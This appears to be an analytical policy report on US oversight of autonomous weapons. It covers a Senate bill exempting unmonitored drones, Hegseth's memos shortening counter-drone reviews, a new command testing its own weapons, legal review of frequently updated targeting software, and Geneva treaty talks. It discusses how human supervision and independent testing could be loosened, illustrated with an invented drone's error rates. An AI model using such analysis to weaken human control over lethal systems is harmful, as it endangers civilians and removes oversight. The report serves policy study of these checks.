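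A drone that flies without a communications link seems unable to comply with a rule that requires supervision and a way to intervene. Lawmakers might allow such drones through an exemption like the one in the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026), the bill on which the committee largely based its text. The bill would exempt a weapon that nobody continuously monitors if it has passed review, the secretary finds it safer and more reliable for the intended use than supervised alternatives, and no congressional defence committee objects within 30 days.

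This is a demanding test if applied honestly. In the invented drone example, an alert operator stops most false alarms and cuts the share of wrong strikes from 51% to about 19%. To do as well, an unsupervised drone with the same detection rate would need a false alarm rate of about 0.2% instead of 1%. Showing that would take roughly 1,350 error-free trials in the conditions of the real mission. But the secretary would make the comparison, and could choose a weak supervised alternative. The committees' power to object is also legally doubtful, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions by a vote of one chamber, let alone one committee.

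In other ways the bill is stricter than the directive. The first review would come before prototyping, and approvals would expire after three years. But it would leave both verifications to one official, the under secretary for research and engineering, who would only have to consult the vice chairman before fielding. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's leading voice in the dispute with Anthropic, currently holds that post. Three reviewers with different jobs are more likely to object than one whose job is to develop new technology. The bill also sorts weapons into two "levels of human judgment" based on whether a failure would pose little or no risk to life, or a moderate to high risk. It does not specify how much judgement a person must exercise at either level.

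Liang describes the House of Representatives' version as instructing the Pentagon to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind, but with fewer specifics and more deference to the department. The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

Neither version had become law by 2 December. Negotiators were then near the end of their talks, and party leaders were reportedly considering combining the act with a government funding bill so that both would pass, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*. Legal 500 identifies the total defence budget and possible renewed military action against Iran as the hardest disputes. Autonomous weapons are a side issue in these talks, so the provisions could be dropped from the final text even if no one argues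 against them. Democrats, who wrote most of the stricter proposals, take control of both chambers in January.

### The case for speed

Pentagon officials think slow approval endangers soldiers. Hegseth first acted on this concern with weapons that shoot down or disable drones, after a surge of unauthorised drone flights over American bases.

Hegseth's memorandum of late September, which The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* summarises, tells officials to treat delay as an operational risk. Lawyers should generally finish reviewing counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Safety reviewers should not repeat a review of the same weapon, in the same configuration and use, unless a material change creates a new risk. If an official has not acted on a request after 30 days,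 the requester notifies Hegseth's office. The memorandum does not authorise anyone to break the law or endanger the public.

The corrected counter-drone guidance of 5 November instructs officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Hegseth wrote, "Protection against the threat of drones will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions".

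He has a point about duplication, since two bases that want the same jammer for the same purpose gain little from two safety reviews. The reporting rule is more worrying than the deadlines, because it counts errors on one side only.

 

Officials must explain in writing why they refuse a request, but they file no comparable report on the risk of acting when they approve a faulty weapon. Most things in the sky over an American base are harmless, so a mistaken engagement could hit a light aircraft.

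The deadlines also matter because Directive 3000.09 exempts some weapons from senior approval. Jammers, and supervised guns that defend a base against drone attacks, are generally exempt, so the safety and legal reviews that Hegseth wants to shorten are among the main checks left on them.

#### Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September Hegseth announced a new military command to build and supply autonomous systems for all the services. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", he said, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. He argued that cheap computing and commercial manufacturing have spread precise, low-cost weapons, and that the United States now needs quantity as well as quality. Drones cause an estimated 70% of Russian casualties in the war in Ukraine, which supports his argument.

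The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon aims to begin initial operation by 1 October 2027 and plans to send Trump a candidate for commander by 7 January. She writes that Congress must authorise a new command of this type. The National Law Review holds that the president can create it under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, as he did with US Space Command in 2019. That precedent favours the National Law Review's view. The Senate would still have to confirm the commander, and the special buying powers that Hegseth wants may require legislation. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support in Congress as weak.

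The most important safety question is who would test the command's weapons. The National Law Review notes that the Senate committee's draft would create a similar command with authority over its own operational testing. An organisation that buys drones, trains their crews and is under orders to field the drones quickly would also decide whether they work. It would know the soldiers' needs better than anyone and could fix faults sooner. But it would be tempted to approve weapons before they are ready, and the Pentagon's independent test office exists to counter that temptation.

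### Legal reviews of software that keeps changing

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires similar reviews. Directive 3000.09 calls for a preliminary review before formal development and a full review before fielding.

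A central question in a legal review of the invented drone is whether soldiers can direct it at a specific military objective. The answer depends on the error rates, the terrain and the limits on the mission, so a lawyer needs test results as much as a description of the weapon. By contrast, lawyers reviewing a rifle bullet can ask whether it causes needless suffering, and the answer will hold for every bullet of the same design. Approving the drone for summer farmland, with a stated false alarm rate and no more than 20 minutes in the air, gives a commander limits to follow, whereas approving it "for use against armoured vehicles" leaves out the conditions that determine whether soldiers can direct it properly.

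Suppose a later software update meant to help the drone see through smoke also raises its false alarm rate from 1% to 3%. The 198 harmless objects would produce about 5.9 false alarms instead of 2, and 76% of all alarms would be wrong. The airframe, the warhead and the description in the file would stay the same.

The directive also requires legal reviews of modifications, but new versions may arrive faster than lawyers can assess them. If developers released an update every two weeks and each review took three months, the army would either use software that no lawyer had reviewed or stay about six versions behind. Ten-day reviews would barely keep up, and only if the test results were ready on the first day. Under the Coons and Reed bill, an approval would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant", which could mean 78 versions at one update every two weeks.

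Measured behaviour would be a better trigger for a new review. Lawyers could approve the drone on condition that its false alarm rate stays below a stated limit on a fixed and secret set of test objects. An update would then need a new legal review only if it pushed the rate above the limit, regardless of how much code the developers had changed. The legal review would be only as good as the test set, and this approach would not work for a weapon that learned during the mission.

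Even a thorough review covers only the weapon, so the commander still has to judge each launch.

### Talks in Geneva and New York

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one state can block an agreement. A group of government experts has worked on a text under the convention for several years. Drafts from 2025 called for testing, legal review and "context-appropriate human judgement and control", the last partly through limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. This work led to the text of September 2026.

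The drafts' phrase combines two rival ideas. American officials prefer "judgement", which a commander can exercise before launch, while many treaty supporters insist on "control", which suggests that a person can still affect what happens. "Context-appropriate" lets each state decide how much judgement or control a mission needs. The operator of the hypothetical drone could claim to meet the requirement by choosing the square and the time limit.

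In 2026, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, voted 163 to 5 for a resolution on these weapons. The Assembly decides by majority, so no single state could block the resolution, but its resolutions do not bind states on such matters. The convention's members then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November and agreed on a two-year mandate for further work, but did not decide whether the result would be legally binding.

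The question of legal force has divided the main participants for years.

| Participant | Position | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Existing law plus voluntary good practice; no new treaty | Autonomy can make attacks more precise and spare civilians |
| Russia | No new treaty; keep the talks under the 1980 convention | Existing law is enough; machines may err less than people |
| China | Ban the use of a narrow class of fully autonomous weapons | Some weapons are unacceptable, others are legitimate |
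| ICRC | Ban weapons with unpredictable effects and weapons that target people; restrict the rest | Users cannot judge the legality of attacks they cannot foresee; machines should not decide to kill people |
| Treaty supporters, including Austria and Mexico | A binding treaty with bans and limits | General rules leave too much to each army's interpretation |

China's position is further from the treaty supporters' than it sounds. In a 2022 paper, Chinese diplomats listed five features of unacceptable weapons, including that nobody can stop them once they start and that they learn on their own and evolve beyond what people expect. The hypothetical drone stops after 20 minutes and doesn't learn in flight, so a ban on such weapons would probably not cover it. Russia voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject, in 2023, and China abstained.

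The American argument about precision is a serious one, because a treaty that banned a more precise weapon could leave armies using a less precise one. The ICRC's proposal partly answers it by allowing autonomous weapons against military objects in limited areas away from civilians. Under that proposal, the hypothetical drone might be legal over an empty training ground that enemy tanks had occupied, but illegal over the farmland. A harder objection is that the states most likely to use these weapons would not join a treaty. Supporters could still write one among themselves, outside the Geneva talks, as states did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, but it still made mines harder to sell and to defend in public. A ban on software would be harder to verify, because software can't be identified by sight as a mine can.

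### What an outsider can check

| Requirement | What someone outside the army can see |
|---|---|
| Senior approval, or a waiver | Usually nothing |
| Realistic testing | Summaries, if auditors or the test office publish them |
| A person able to supervise and stop the weapon | Whether the wreck has an antenna, but not whether anyone was watching |
| Records of target selection | Nothing, unless the army hands them over or readable memory survives |
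| Limits on area and time | Where and when the drone struck, but not the limits the operator set |
| No targeting of people | Categories in captured software, which the next update can change |

Treaties on large missiles worked partly because inspectors could count launchers and satellites could see them. Inspectors have nothing comparable to count when checking for autonomy, because a drone that passes inspection as a remotely piloted weapon can receive search-and-attack software later that day.

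Auditors with legal access can find out more than outsiders. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office published a survey of officials on ten American military AI projects, out of more than 300. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office responsible for teaching those principles had filled three of its ten positions. Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. Still, the finding on monitoring matters because Directive 3000.09 requires a monitoring regime before an autonomous weapon that needs senior review goes into service, and officials who do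 not know about this requirement cannot plan for it.

The incident database in the Senate committee's draft would give auditors more useful evidence than opinions if it also recorded how often soldiers used each weapon. Without that count, three wrong strikes in 30 missions would look the same as three in 3,000.

Negotiators could favour requirements whose violation leaves physical evidence. For example, if a rule says drones must disarm themselves when their time limit expires, investigators could check compliance by examining drones that failed to explode, without reading their code. One warhead still live after the limit might be a malfunction, but twenty of the same type would be evidence that the army had ignored the rule.
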